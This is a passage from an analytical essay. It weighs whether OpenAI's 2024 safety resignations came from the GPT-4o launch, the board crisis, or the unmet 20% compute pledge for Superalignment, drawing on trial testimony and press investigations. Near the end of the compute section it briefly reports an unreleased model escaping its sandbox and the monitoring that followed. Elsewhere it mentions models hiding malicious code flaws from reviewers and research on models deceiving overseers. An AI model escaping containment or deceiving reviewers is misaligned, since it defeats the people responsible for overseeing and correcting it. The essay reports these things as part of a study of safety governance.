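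His $7 billion stake gave him a financial reason to protect OpenAI, but he also runs a competing laboratory. Musk's lawyers tried unsuccessfully to have him treated as a hostile witness because of the stake. His criticism of Altman could have cost him money, which makes it more believable than his defence of the for-profit structure.

Rosie Campbell, whom Musk's side called as a witness on 7 May, gave the clearest evidence of a change in the company. She said that when she joined in 2021, OpenAI was "very research-focused" and people often talked about AGI and safety, but that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization" (TechCrunch, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*). She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's reinstatement lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, according to The Mendocino Voice.

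OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that building AGI would probably take a lot of money, which weakens any argument that selling products in itself betrays the mission. But she distinguished building AGI from achieving the mission, and said that computing power for commercial products was "not necessarily needed" for the mission. She also conceded, as her "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. That was an effective point against Musk, but it is little help in judging whether OpenAI had become less careful.

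Campbell's best example came from India, where Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through its search engine Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She conceded that the model itself posed no great risk. She worried about the precedent, because the company needed safety processes that people would reliably follow once the technology became more powerful. Almost the same argument could apply to GPT-4o, because if a harmless model passes a hurried test, the company may conclude that it can hurry the next one.

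When Campbell left at the end of 2024, she gave a similar but narrower account. She wrote in a message to colleagues that "some of the shifts over the last year" had unsettled her. That period includes the GPT-4o launch and the end of the Superalignment team, and it begins roughly when the board crisis ended. The immediate prompt was the departure of Miles Brundage, a close colleague, which led OpenAI to dissolve the AGI Readiness team, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. In court, she described a slower drift that started soon after 2021. The two accounts are compatible, but the message is better evidence of what bothered her when she resigned, because she wrote it before anyone asked her to testify for one side of a lawsuit.

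Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies AI safety, testified for OpenAI that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He joined the company's board in August 2024, after the resignations, so his experience there did not cover the dispute that led to them.

No witness seems to have discussed GPT-4o. The trial coverage mentions GPT-4 in India, the original launch of ChatGPT, and GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in November 2023. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. He asked David Schizer, a nonprofit expert paid by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

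The absence of GPT-4o from the former chief scientist's testimony is slight evidence against the view that its launch triggered the resignations. Musk's lawyers wanted examples of OpenAI neglecting its mission, and a resignation over a rushed launch would have been a useful one. But they were mostly trying to prove that Altman had deceived the old board and that the charity had lost value to investors, and the launch did little to support either claim.

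On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued after the legal time limits of two to three years had run out. The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. The ruling did not address whether the accusations were true, so OpenAI's supporters can't cite it as a finding that the company took safety seriously. The court also made no finding about why Sutskever and Leike resigned.

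### The board crisis as a rival explanation

When the two men resigned in May 2024, many people thought first of Altman's firing the previous November. Piper wrote that people were asking that week whether OpenAI had forced the men out, whether their departure was delayed fallout from the firing, and whether they were protesting against some secret and dangerous project. None of the questions Piper listed was about GPT-4o, which anyone could try.

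The fallout from Altman's firing is enough to explain Sutskever's departure. He had tried to remove Altman and failed, then stayed away from the company for six months. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman ever since, despite attempts to repair the relationship. It is hard to see how he could have stayed chief scientist under a chief executive he had accused of lying. He would probably have left in 2024 even without the GPT-4o launch.

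Unlike Sutskever, Leike hadn't been on the board, and he kept working for six months after Altman came back. His thread contains no accusation of dishonesty, a charge that recurs in the testimony of Sutskever and the former directors. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire Altman, spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Leike wrote about priorities and computing power, and he traced the problem back over years, so a breakdown of trust in November 2023 can't account for his complaint.

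The crisis could still have affected Leike indirectly. While Sutskever was away, Leike had to compete for computing power without the help of a chief scientist who believed the work of Leike's team mattered most. Leike dated the struggle to "the past few months", which would fit that period well. There is no direct evidence for this, but if it is right, the crisis helped cause Leike's resignation by weakening safety research in its competition with products, which is consistent with the shared-cause reading.

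The board's loss of trust in Altman was partly about how OpenAI released its products. According to TechCrunch, the deployment in India was one of the red flags that led the board to fire him, and he had also failed to tell the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT. These were failures of honesty or oversight, but they concerned product releases that bypassed the people who were supposed to check them. Trust and product safety were therefore less separate than in OpenAI's preferred account, in which the board lost trust in Altman for reasons unrelated to product safety.

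The board crisis therefore doesn't rule out the shared-cause reading, but it makes that reading much less necessary to explain Sutskever's departure than Leike's. If a scrupulously honest chief executive had replaced Altman in November 2023 and kept the same product schedule and division of computing power, Sutskever might well have stayed, while Leike would probably have left anyway.

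## Computing power and staff for safety research

Products could have directly displaced the departing researchers' work only by taking the chips it needed. Training a large AI model, running it for customers and experimenting on it all require graphics processing units, or GPUs, and an hour of GPU time spent on one is unavailable for the others. Leike had complained about a shortage of computing power, or "compute", in his farewell thread. The complaint was embarrassing for OpenAI because the company had publicly promised his field of research a fifth of the computing power it had.

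### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI worded its promise in two ways in its July 2023 announcement. Just after naming the new team and its leaders, the company wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment, and that it expected "many teams to contribute".

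The words "secured to date" limited the promise to chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In an interview, Leike told Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that this meant everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had ordered. Many outsiders missed this limit, including the Center for AI Safety, whose newsletter described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute".

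"Over the next four years" is harder to interpret. It could mean that a fifth of the 2023 chips would be used for alignment for all four years, or that the team would get a fixed budget, equal to one year's use of that fifth, to spread over the four years. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, Fortune, 21 May 2024) said OpenAI never told the team which it meant, and thought the company might even have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

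Suppose OpenAI had 100 GPUs in July 2023 and later doubled its fleet to 200. If safety research had continuous use of a fifth of the 2023 fleet, it would have 20 GPUs, or 10% of the larger fleet. If it instead had a fixed total of 20 GPU-years, used evenly over four years, it could run five GPUs at a time, or 2.5% of the larger fleet.

| Reading of the pledge | GPUs working on alignment | Share of the original 100 | Share once the fleet is 200 | Share once the fleet is 400 |
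|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has | 20, then 40, then 80 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A standing fifth of the 2023 fleet | 20 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| A fixed budget, spread evenly | 5 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| A fixed budget, mostly saved for the fourth year | 1 in each of the first three years | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |

If OpenAI meant to save most of the compute for the end, it could give alignment research almost nothing until mid-2026 without breaking its pledge. That schedule would have suited the research plan fairly well, even if it sounds like a legalistic excuse, because the team would need most of its compute only after building its automated alignment researcher. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale yet.

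The announcement also left open who would use the chips. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", since another team that was good at scaling things up might end up using much of it. OpenAI relied on this point a year later, when US senators asked what it was doing to honor the pledge, or else what percentage safety research was getting, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz. OpenAI answered that it still upheld the commitment and had always meant it for safety work across the company, but it didn't say how much compute it had used so far. Altman wrote in a post on 1 August 2024, reproduced by NDTV, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

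Altman's version of the pledge is much broader than the original. In 2023 OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, not for the safety of current models. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could meet part of its pledge by testing products it was about to sell, such as GPT-4o.

### What the team got

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people who knew how the Superalignment team worked. All of them said that it never received anything close to the pledged 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but higher-ups routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

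In December 2023, the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Five of the six sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after the fight between Altman and the board in November 2023. The sixth disagreed and said the team had been short of compute from the start. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a shortage can exist from the start and still get worse.

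In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in a New Yorker investigation of Altman. The blogger thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn two years earlier, so the two articles may not have ten separate sources between them.

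Even a share of 1% to 2% doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the pledge. If its fleet had doubled since July 2023, that share would equal 2% to 4% of the 2023 fleet, a little less than the pledge required if the budget was spread evenly. If the fleet had quadrupled, it would equal 4% to 8%, which might be enough. But old chips do less work than new ones, so the team probably had less computing power than the percentage suggests. Few readers of the 2023 announcement would have expected such a small share.

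The refused requests are better evidence than the percentage, because Leike had said in July 2023 that the team might need much less than the full 20% and still had to work out how to use it well. The team had experiments it wanted to run and couldn't get the chips, even though it was nowhere near 20%. It would have had no grievance if it had left compute unused because it had no experiments ready. The evidence lacks a comparison with other research groups, though. Flex compute was scarce, so OpenAI may have turned many of them down too.

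Leike took his complaint to Murati. According to the New Yorker, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is an account of a private conversation, published two years after Leike left, but it's the most damaging evidence in the dispute over compute. If OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, or if other teams were already using it for alignment, Murati could have said so, but in this account she didn't. Her reply is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to the senators that it was upholding the commitment.

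Leike had once thought the figure was realistic. When Filan (2023) asked him in *24*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk, why OpenAI had picked 20% rather than 5% or 80%, he said the share had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. If it were much larger, people might doubt that OpenAI could keep its promise, because it still needed a lot of compute to train new models. He was also fairly confident that the team could get more if it found a good use for it.

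The New Yorker article suggests that the pledge also helped OpenAI keep researchers. Altman had talked in early 2023 about endowing a prize for alignment research, but then favored an in-house team. The compute he offered was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told the magazine that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". The worst part for thezvi is that OpenAI came up with the promise itself, people made career decisions because of it, and then an executive told them it had never been realistic. If some researchers stayed at OpenAI because of the 20%, losing it would be a good reason to leave, even without a dispute over any particular product.

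There is less evidence that the team was short of staff. Leike told Filan that it had about 20 members in July 2023 and might reach 30 by the end of the year. Kahn reported that, after several departures, about 25 remained when the team broke up. None of the sources describes managers moving its researchers to product work before May 2024.

### Did GPT-4o take the chips?

None of these sources attributes the shortage to GPT-4o. Kahn's article, published eight days after the launch, mentions the model only in connection with the dispute over Scarlett Johansson's voice. According to the New Yorker, the researchers believed that OpenAI was reserving better hardware for "profit-generating activities", a category that covers everything the company sold. OpenAI disputes this broader claim.

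GPT-4o must have used some of the chips the team wanted, but so did ChatGPT's existing models, Sora, and experiments for the next frontier model. After its launch, GPT-4o may have eased the shortage because it was cheaper to run than GPT-4 Turbo. Giving it to free users, though, would have increased demand. Without OpenAI's internal allocation records, outsiders can't work out how much of the shortfall was due to any one model.

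It may also be more accurate to say that alignment research competed for compute with model training than with products. In July 2023, the competing use that worried Leike was training frontier models. OpenAI sold access to those models, but it also regarded building them as its central research mission. A company with no commercial products could still have denied compute to alignment research in order to train a bigger model sooner, although it would have had trouble paying for the chips.

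Internal politics may also explain why the team's access to compute worsened after November 2023. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Some reports said he was still co-leading the team remotely, but the sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. Products probably needed more compute at the same time, since OpenAI had presented GPT-4 Turbo and custom chatbots less than two weeks before the board fired Altman. The two explanations are compatible, because when chips are scarce, a group without a powerful advocate tends to lose them to groups that bring in money.

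In Big Technology's 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said OpenAI still didn't have enough compute for even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. His comment is weak evidence about 2024, but it makes Murati's reported answer easier to understand. If a company is always short of compute, giving a fifth of it to research with no immediate customers will look unrealistic every year.

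But OpenAI has since accepted using about that much computing power for safety. In August 2026, an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company then paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This matches the 2023 figure by coincidence, and monitoring models while they run is not the research that OpenAI had promised to fund. Still, the episode suggests that how much computing power seems realistic to devote to safety depends partly on how close the danger seems to the people allocating it.

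This evidence somewhat weakens the trigger reading. Leike's team was short of compute well before the launch, possibly from its first day, and if the pledge was never realistic, no single model can have caused it to fail. The evidence strengthens the shared-cause reading, because OpenAI had made a specific commitment to safety research and its leaders repeatedly put other work first. Knowing what that other work was could strengthen this reading further.

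### The break-up of the team

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. This decision can't have caused the resignations unless the team's two leaders knew about it beforehand, and there is no evidence that they did. OpenAI may have disbanded the team because both leaders had left within a week, but it could have appointed new leaders, as it appointed a new chief scientist.

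Altman and Brockman described the company's approach in a joint reply to Leike on X, which Kahn quotes. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. A researcher who works beside the people training a model can test an idea on it immediately, and may get compute through the project without asking for it separately.

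OpenAI had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm, and two weeks after the resignations The Information argued that this might help safety. Several AI safety experts told its reporter, Aaron Holmes, that separating the team from other researchers may have been a mistake, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". The dispute over compute looks much like that. Leike's team had to ask executives for chips that other groups also wanted, so each side could see the other as an obstacle.

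Holmes also thought the critics had good reason to be skeptical. The new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, and he and the other directors on the new Safety and Security Committee made up half of the company's board.

The integration argument is more convincing for safety work on current products than for the research of Leike's team, which dealt with problems that "we don't really have yet", as he told Wiblin in 2023. His example was a model that hides a malicious flaw in code so well that no human reviewer can find it. GPT-4 wasn't capable enough to do that. A product team has little reason to work on flaws its current model can't produce, so research on them is likely to come last unless someone has a budget for it. The two kinds of work overlap, since the original Superalignment plan included experiments on existing models, but they have different deadlines.

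Breaking up the team also made the 20% pledge harder to check. Its members had been able to compare the computing power they received with what OpenAI had promised. Once they were spread across the company, outsiders could no longer easily tell whether GPUs were being used for alignment research or ordinary model development.

Zico Kolter, the director who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the company's defence at the Musk trial in May 2026. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that he listed separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy, plus others that carry out investigations. He said other teams were doing some of the research of the disbanded Superalignment and AGI Readiness groups. His testimony shows that safety work continued at OpenAI and that the company still had an alignment team. But he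 said only that "some" of the disbanded groups' research continued, and his total of about 200 safety staff includes many people who write rules and guardrails for current products, so it doesn't show how many were working on systems smarter than people.

Rosie Campbell's testimony is a partial answer to Kolter, because it shows that reassigning people doesn't necessarily preserve their research. According to The Mendocino Voice, she testified that OpenAI gave members of the dissolved teams a chance to find other jobs inside the company, but she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. But she came from AGI Readiness, which dealt with how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI, and a machine learning researcher from Superalignment would have had an easier time finding a place.

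Critics have also emphasised a remark by an OpenAI representative in 2026. When the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. The remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's research, because it came from a confused press officer and conflicts with Kolter's sworn description of an alignment team. Altman's own comments to the magazine are stronger evidence. He said his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", although in 2023 he had offered that kind of research a fifth of the company's computing power. He promised that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

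## Insider accounts of the GPT-4o safety tests

Leike's complaint about computing power concerned research on future systems. The Preparedness team was responsible for testing GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, and three news organisations published insider accounts of those tests. The Washington Post published the first on 12 July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted it in full. *The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI* (Seetharaman, 2024), a blog's repost of a Wall Street Journal article of 27 September, added details about working conditions. Four days later, Kahn and colleagues published a third account in Fortune. The accounts agree that OpenAI rushed the testing but differ on how long it took and how much work remained on launch day.

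### Preparing for a model that wasn't ready

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework, which was less than five months old at launch. The framework calls for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and for outside auditors if the risks seem high enough. Running this procedure for the first time would have been awkward even with plenty of time.

The Preparedness representative who spoke to the Post had told Murati and other leaders in April that time was short. A few weeks before the launch, the team began "dry runs" so it could start testing "the moment we have the model". It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

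The team was still waiting for the finished model and couldn't begin the tests until it arrived. They had to finish by the presentation, which OpenAI had scheduled for the day before Google's conference. The model came late and the date didn't move, which was enough to leave the team short of time even if no one cancelled a planned test.

The fallback plan agreed in April was to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. This was the most sensible part of the arrangement. A company that can only launch or cancel has a strong incentive to explain away a bad result. Having a second-best version ready lets it act on the result without losing much.

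But the plan worked only if alarming results arrived before the launch. OpenAI could have switched versions in response to a result on 11 May, but two weeks later the public was already using the model. A dispute over the model's persuasion rating did arise after the launch. The plan also let OpenAI's leaders, who had set the launch date, decide what counted as alarming. And the representative didn't explain how thoroughly the team had tested the earlier version. If GPT-4o was the first big trial of the framework, the earlier version may have gone through only part of it.

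The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. This may matter more than the testers' long hours. The group exists so that someone other than the testers and the executives reviews the evidence before a release, and a hurried reviewer can check little more than whether the summary makes sense. OpenAI's framework gives the group a fast-track process for emergencies, but a rival's conference is not an emergency. None of the three accounts mentions OpenAI using this process.

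OpenAI sent employees invitations to a launch party before the tests had begun. A source complained to the Post that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and said, "We basically failed at the process." The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because companies book rooms in advance and, under the fallback plan, some version of GPT-4o would probably have come out on 13 May whatever the tests found. Still, the invitations suggest that the people organising the launch didn't see cancelling it as a real possibility.

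### One week or nine days

According to the Post, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Other accounts give nine days, but the two figures cover slightly different things. The Preparedness evaluations took one week, as a representative of the team confirmed. Seetharaman reports that OpenAI gave its researchers nine days for "more comprehensive safety testing than initially planned", while Kahn and colleagues report in Fortune that "teams", in the plural, had nine days for their safety assessments. The longer figure could therefore include preparation, writing up results, or the work of other safety teams.

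"A week" and "nine days" may simply describe the same period. The launch was on Monday 13 May, so nine days ending the day before would run from Saturday 4 May to Sunday 12 May, which is one working week with a weekend at each end. This is a guess, because none of the reports gives a starting date, but the two extra days hardly affect the question of whether OpenAI rushed the tests.

By Seetharaman's account, which mentions "more comprehensive" testing, OpenAI asked for more testing than it had planned but didn't allow enough time for it. This differs from the usual account, in which executives cut the tests down. A company with no concern for safety would probably not have added tests, but adding work without extending the deadline makes it likely that the work will be done badly. Seetharaman reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work.

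Nine 20-hour days add up to 180 hours, or four and a half ordinary working weeks. Hardly anyone could keep that up, so the figure probably applies to the worst days or the most overworked people. The long hours are still relevant to the quality of the results, because exhausted people make mistakes and teams catch them by double-checking.

Kahn and colleagues reported that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" by the time of the launch. Seetharaman reported that the first results came from incomplete data. In both accounts, those preliminary results indicated that GPT-4o was safe to release. The Preparedness representative, by contrast, said a week was enough to complete the tests. The disagreement may be about what "complete" means, since a team can run every planned test and still have answers to grade, odd results to repeat and figures to check.

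The most serious claim is that safety teams "pleaded" with Murati for more time and that she refused. The Preparedness representative said his team had the full support of top executives. Both accounts could be true if executives gave the team money, staff and a fallback version, but not a later launch date. The people who pleaded may also have been on other safety teams or unaware of the fallback plan.

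| Point | The Post, in the Sun Journal | The Journal, by Seetharaman | Fortune, by Kahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the tests | A single week | Nine days | Nine days |
| Working hours | "Stressful", according to OpenAI | 20-hour days | Days of 20 hours or more |
| Objections to the schedule | Employees complained | Some employees said more time could have caught a problem before launch | Murati refused pleas for more time |
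| State of the tests at launch | Complete, according to the Preparedness representative | First results based on incomplete data, with no double-checking | Not entirely concluded or verified |
| Fallback version | Agreed in April | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### OpenAI's side

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Held said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, and had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

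More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June, according to the system card that OpenAI published in August. About ten weeks of that work came before the launch, so it is wrong to say that OpenAI tested the model for only a week. In a separate safety update, OpenAI said it had used the weaknesses of earlier versions to build tests for later ones.

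External red teaming could not replace the Preparedness tests. The outside testers worked on snapshots of the model from different stages of training, and further training can change how a model behaves. They were looking for ways to make the model misbehave, while the Preparedness team had to produce the ratings that release depended on. The outside testers also continued working for about six weeks after OpenAI released the text version to the public.

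Holding back the voice feature reduced the risk from the most novel part of GPT-4o, but it didn't give anyone more time to examine the text and image version, which OpenAI released on 13 May.

The Preparedness representative was franker than the spokesperson. He said the team hadn't skimped on the tests, but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and said this was "just not the best way to do it". The team was rethinking its whole approach. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he told the Post. Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. This doesn't prove that the results were wrong, since a team can do adequate work under pressure. But OpenAI would have had little reason to promise more time if it had been happy with the schedule for GPT-4o.

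By the autumn OpenAI was more guarded. A spokeswoman declined to respond to most specific points in Seetharaman's article and said the company disagreed with its "characterizations". OpenAI told Axios it had "followed a deliberate and empirical safety process". It said its confidence in the risk assessment was affirmed by hundreds of millions of people using GPT-4o safely since May (*OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit*, 2024).

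Safe use after the launch is poor evidence that the tests were good, because a model that poses no catastrophic risk will cause no catastrophe even if it is tested badly. In its published replies to the three news organisations, OpenAI didn't specifically dispute the number of days, the long hours or the party invitations.

### How much the three reports prove

The Post relied on Held, the Preparedness representative and three people familiar with the matter, who feared retaliation. Seetharaman interviewed current and former employees and people close to the company, but didn't say how many. Fortune's sources feared breaking the nondisclosure terms in their employment or exit agreements. One of them seems to have been the source for the claims about the nine days, the 20-hour days and the refused pleas. Another called the launch "unusually chaotic even by OpenAI standards".

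Kahn and colleagues wrote that multiple sources had independently confirmed the parts of their timeline that the Journal had already published. That makes simple copying unlikely, but the same people could have spoken to both publications. The Preparedness team was small, so few people can have had first-hand knowledge, and the three reports could easily depend on fewer than ten people. Other coverage often just repeats these reports. For example, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) repeated the Post's article on the day it came out.

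Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell who ran the tests and who heard about them from a colleague, or whether a source had just lost an argument with Murati. The last possibility is plausible because the Journal and Fortune articles both appeared within a week of Murati's resignation, when people at OpenAI had new reasons to defend or blame her, and the account of the refused pleas is about her. The Journal disclosed that its owner, News Corp, had a licensing deal with OpenAI. If the deal affected the reporting, it probably made it gentler.

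OpenAI almost certainly rushed the tests. The main evidence is that the Preparedness representative, who had good reason to defend his team's work, confirmed that the evaluations took a single week and that the team knew beforehand it would be short of time. Some work was also likely unfinished at the launch, since two publications reported it and OpenAI replied only in general terms. Murati's refusal is plausible, but the only source for it is anonymous.

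Many employees were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought, according to the Post, but the critics weren't saying that GPT-4o was dangerous. Employees expected it to pass, which was reasonable because it wrote about as well as the model before it. This makes the rush less alarming in GPT-4o's case but more worrying as a habit, since testers who expect a model to pass may miss a surprise. Outsiders can't easily check whether the habit continues. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told the Post there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies.

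### What the lawsuits add

Later court cases have added little to these accounts. No witness at the Musk trial seems to have discussed the GPT-4o tests. Adam Raine's parents have made the most detailed allegations, in their lawsuit over his death, but these go further than the public evidence.

The family alleges that moving up the launch "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). According to PPC Land, they also allege that the change compressed months of planned evaluation into seven days. The press investigations don't mention a plan lasting months, and Seetharaman reported that OpenAI expanded the tests. Both accounts could be true if an earlier, longer schedule existed, but showing that would require an internal document.

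The family also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. In Fortune's account, it was Murati who refused to give them more time. Altman may have made the decision and left Murati to deliver it, but none of the three press investigations reports that.

The family's lawyers at Edelson PC still had much to find out when they filed the *First Amended Complaint*. They make their claims about OpenAI "upon information and belief", which means that they believe them but have no first-hand knowledge. They allege that unnamed employees overrode recommendations to delay the launch, and promise to add the names once they learn them. They also allege that OpenAI discovered that its safeguards broke down in long conversations, but they don't know whether it learned this during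 the "truncated safety testing" or in the months afterwards.

Two newer Tech Justice Law Project complaints in other cases, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), quote the remark about the party and attribute it to "an employee". The Post described its source only as one of three people familiar with the matter. The lawyers' inference is reasonable because the source said "we", but they were quoting the Post's anonymous source, not a new witness.

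OpenAI has argued in the Raine case that GPT-4o had extensive mental-health evaluations before launch, according to Times of AI. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes the family's side as complaining that OpenAI's court response ignored how it had rushed the model to market "without full testing". The two sides seem to be arguing partly about different tests. The Preparedness ratings cover only catastrophic risks, so another month of Preparedness testing would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o responded to a suicidal teenager over thousands of messages. The lawsuits could still help settle what happened in May 2024 if a court makes OpenAI's test schedule and internal messages public.

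### The testers were not Leike's team

Madry's Preparedness team carried out the compressed evaluations, and neither Sutskever nor Leike led it. None of the three press investigations reports that either man took part in the tests, asked for more time or objected to the release. The Post didn't claim that the compressed tests led to Leike's resignation, though readers could easily infer this because the article mentioned his resignation soon after describing the tests.

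This is a serious problem for the view that the rushed tests triggered the resignations. Leike may well have known about the rush, and it could have been one more grievance in a long dispute. But if the tests were bad enough to make people resign, the testers should have been among the first to leave. The three reports don't mention any tester who quit over the tests. Two weeks after the launch, Madry joined OpenAI's new Safety and Security Committee.

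The claim that the GPT-4o launch triggered the resignations is even harder to defend for Sutskever. After he resigned, Murati and Brockman visited his home with cards and letters from employees who wanted him back, Seetharaman reported. Altman visited too. Sutskever indicated he was seriously considering returning, but OpenAI withdrew the offer because its executives couldn't work out what his role would be or how he would work with his successor. Someone who had left in protest at GPT-4o would be unlikely to consider rejoining the executives who had just launched it, unless they offered him much more control over safety.

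The tests are much better evidence for the view that the launch and the resignations had a shared cause. A launch date conflicted with a safety procedure, and OpenAI kept the date. Leike didn't run the team affected, so his disappointment over computing power can't explain the episode. The conflict was milder than the phrase "failed at the process" suggests, because the framework set no minimum time for testing, an earlier version was ready, and the staff expected GPT-4o to pass. But the same executive, Murati, reportedly turned down Leike over computing power and the safety teams over the launch date.

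## What OpenAI's published test results show

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o on 8 August 2024, 87 days after it presented the model. The public had been using the text version for nearly all of that time, and some subscribers had had the voice feature since late July. The card contains the results of the tests that staff complained about having to rush, so it is the best public evidence on whether the rush did any damage. But it describes what OpenAI knew in August, and it mixes results from before and after the launch.

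### Months of testing, or one week

External red teaming lasted longest, from early March to late June. More than 100 testers from 29 countries worked in four phases. In phase 1, ten people held single exchanges with early versions of the model. In phase 2, 30 people could also show the model images, hold longer conversations and try out a first set of safeguards. In phase 3, 65 people tested versions closer to release, and in phase 4, 65 people talked to the final candidates in real time through the iPhone app. These numbers total 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

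The card doesn't give dates for the individual phases. Phase 4 used Advanced Voice Mode, which the public didn't get until late July, so most of it probably took place after the launch.

The red teamers concentrated on audio risks, and the model improved during their testing. An early version correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98% of the time. The model's score on questions about a speaker's traits rose from 60% to 84%. On these questions, it was supposed to refuse to guess someone's intelligence, for example, but could give a hedged answer about an accent. Most of this effort went into a feature that OpenAI didn't release in May. For text and images, the company reported no new risks beyond those it had described for GPT-4 and its image-reading version.

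The Preparedness team ran its own evaluations while OpenAI was training and developing the model, and finished with a pre-launch check described in the card as a "final sweep". This was almost certainly the week of testing that insiders described to the press. The card doesn't give the sweep's length or identify which results came from it, so readers can't tell which results were rushed.

After releasing the text version, OpenAI also had two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, assess the model. METR measures what AI models can do on their own, and Apollo Research studies whether models could deceive the people overseeing them.

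| Work | Who did it | When | Could it affect the 13 May release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | More than 100 outside testers | Early March to late June | Partly, since about ten weeks came before the launch |
| Earlier Preparedness evaluations | OpenAI | During training and development | Yes, but on unfinished versions |
| Final sweep | OpenAI | Just before the launch, for one week by insiders' accounts | Yes |
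| Outside assessments | METR and Apollo Research | After the text release | No |

A spokesperson's claim that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for months and an employee's claim that the team had had a week could therefore both be true. The week matters more for the risk ratings, because only the final tests covered something close to what OpenAI released. How much it matters depends on the earlier results. If an almost finished version had scored far below a threshold in April, the team only had to check in May that the scores had not risen sharply. A week may be plenty for that, but it is much less likely to be enough when the model scores close to the threshold.

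### Hacking, biology and autonomy

The Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o as borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else. These ratings were for the model before safeguards. OpenAI's release rule applied to the rating after safeguards, but a model that qualifies without them should also qualify with them.

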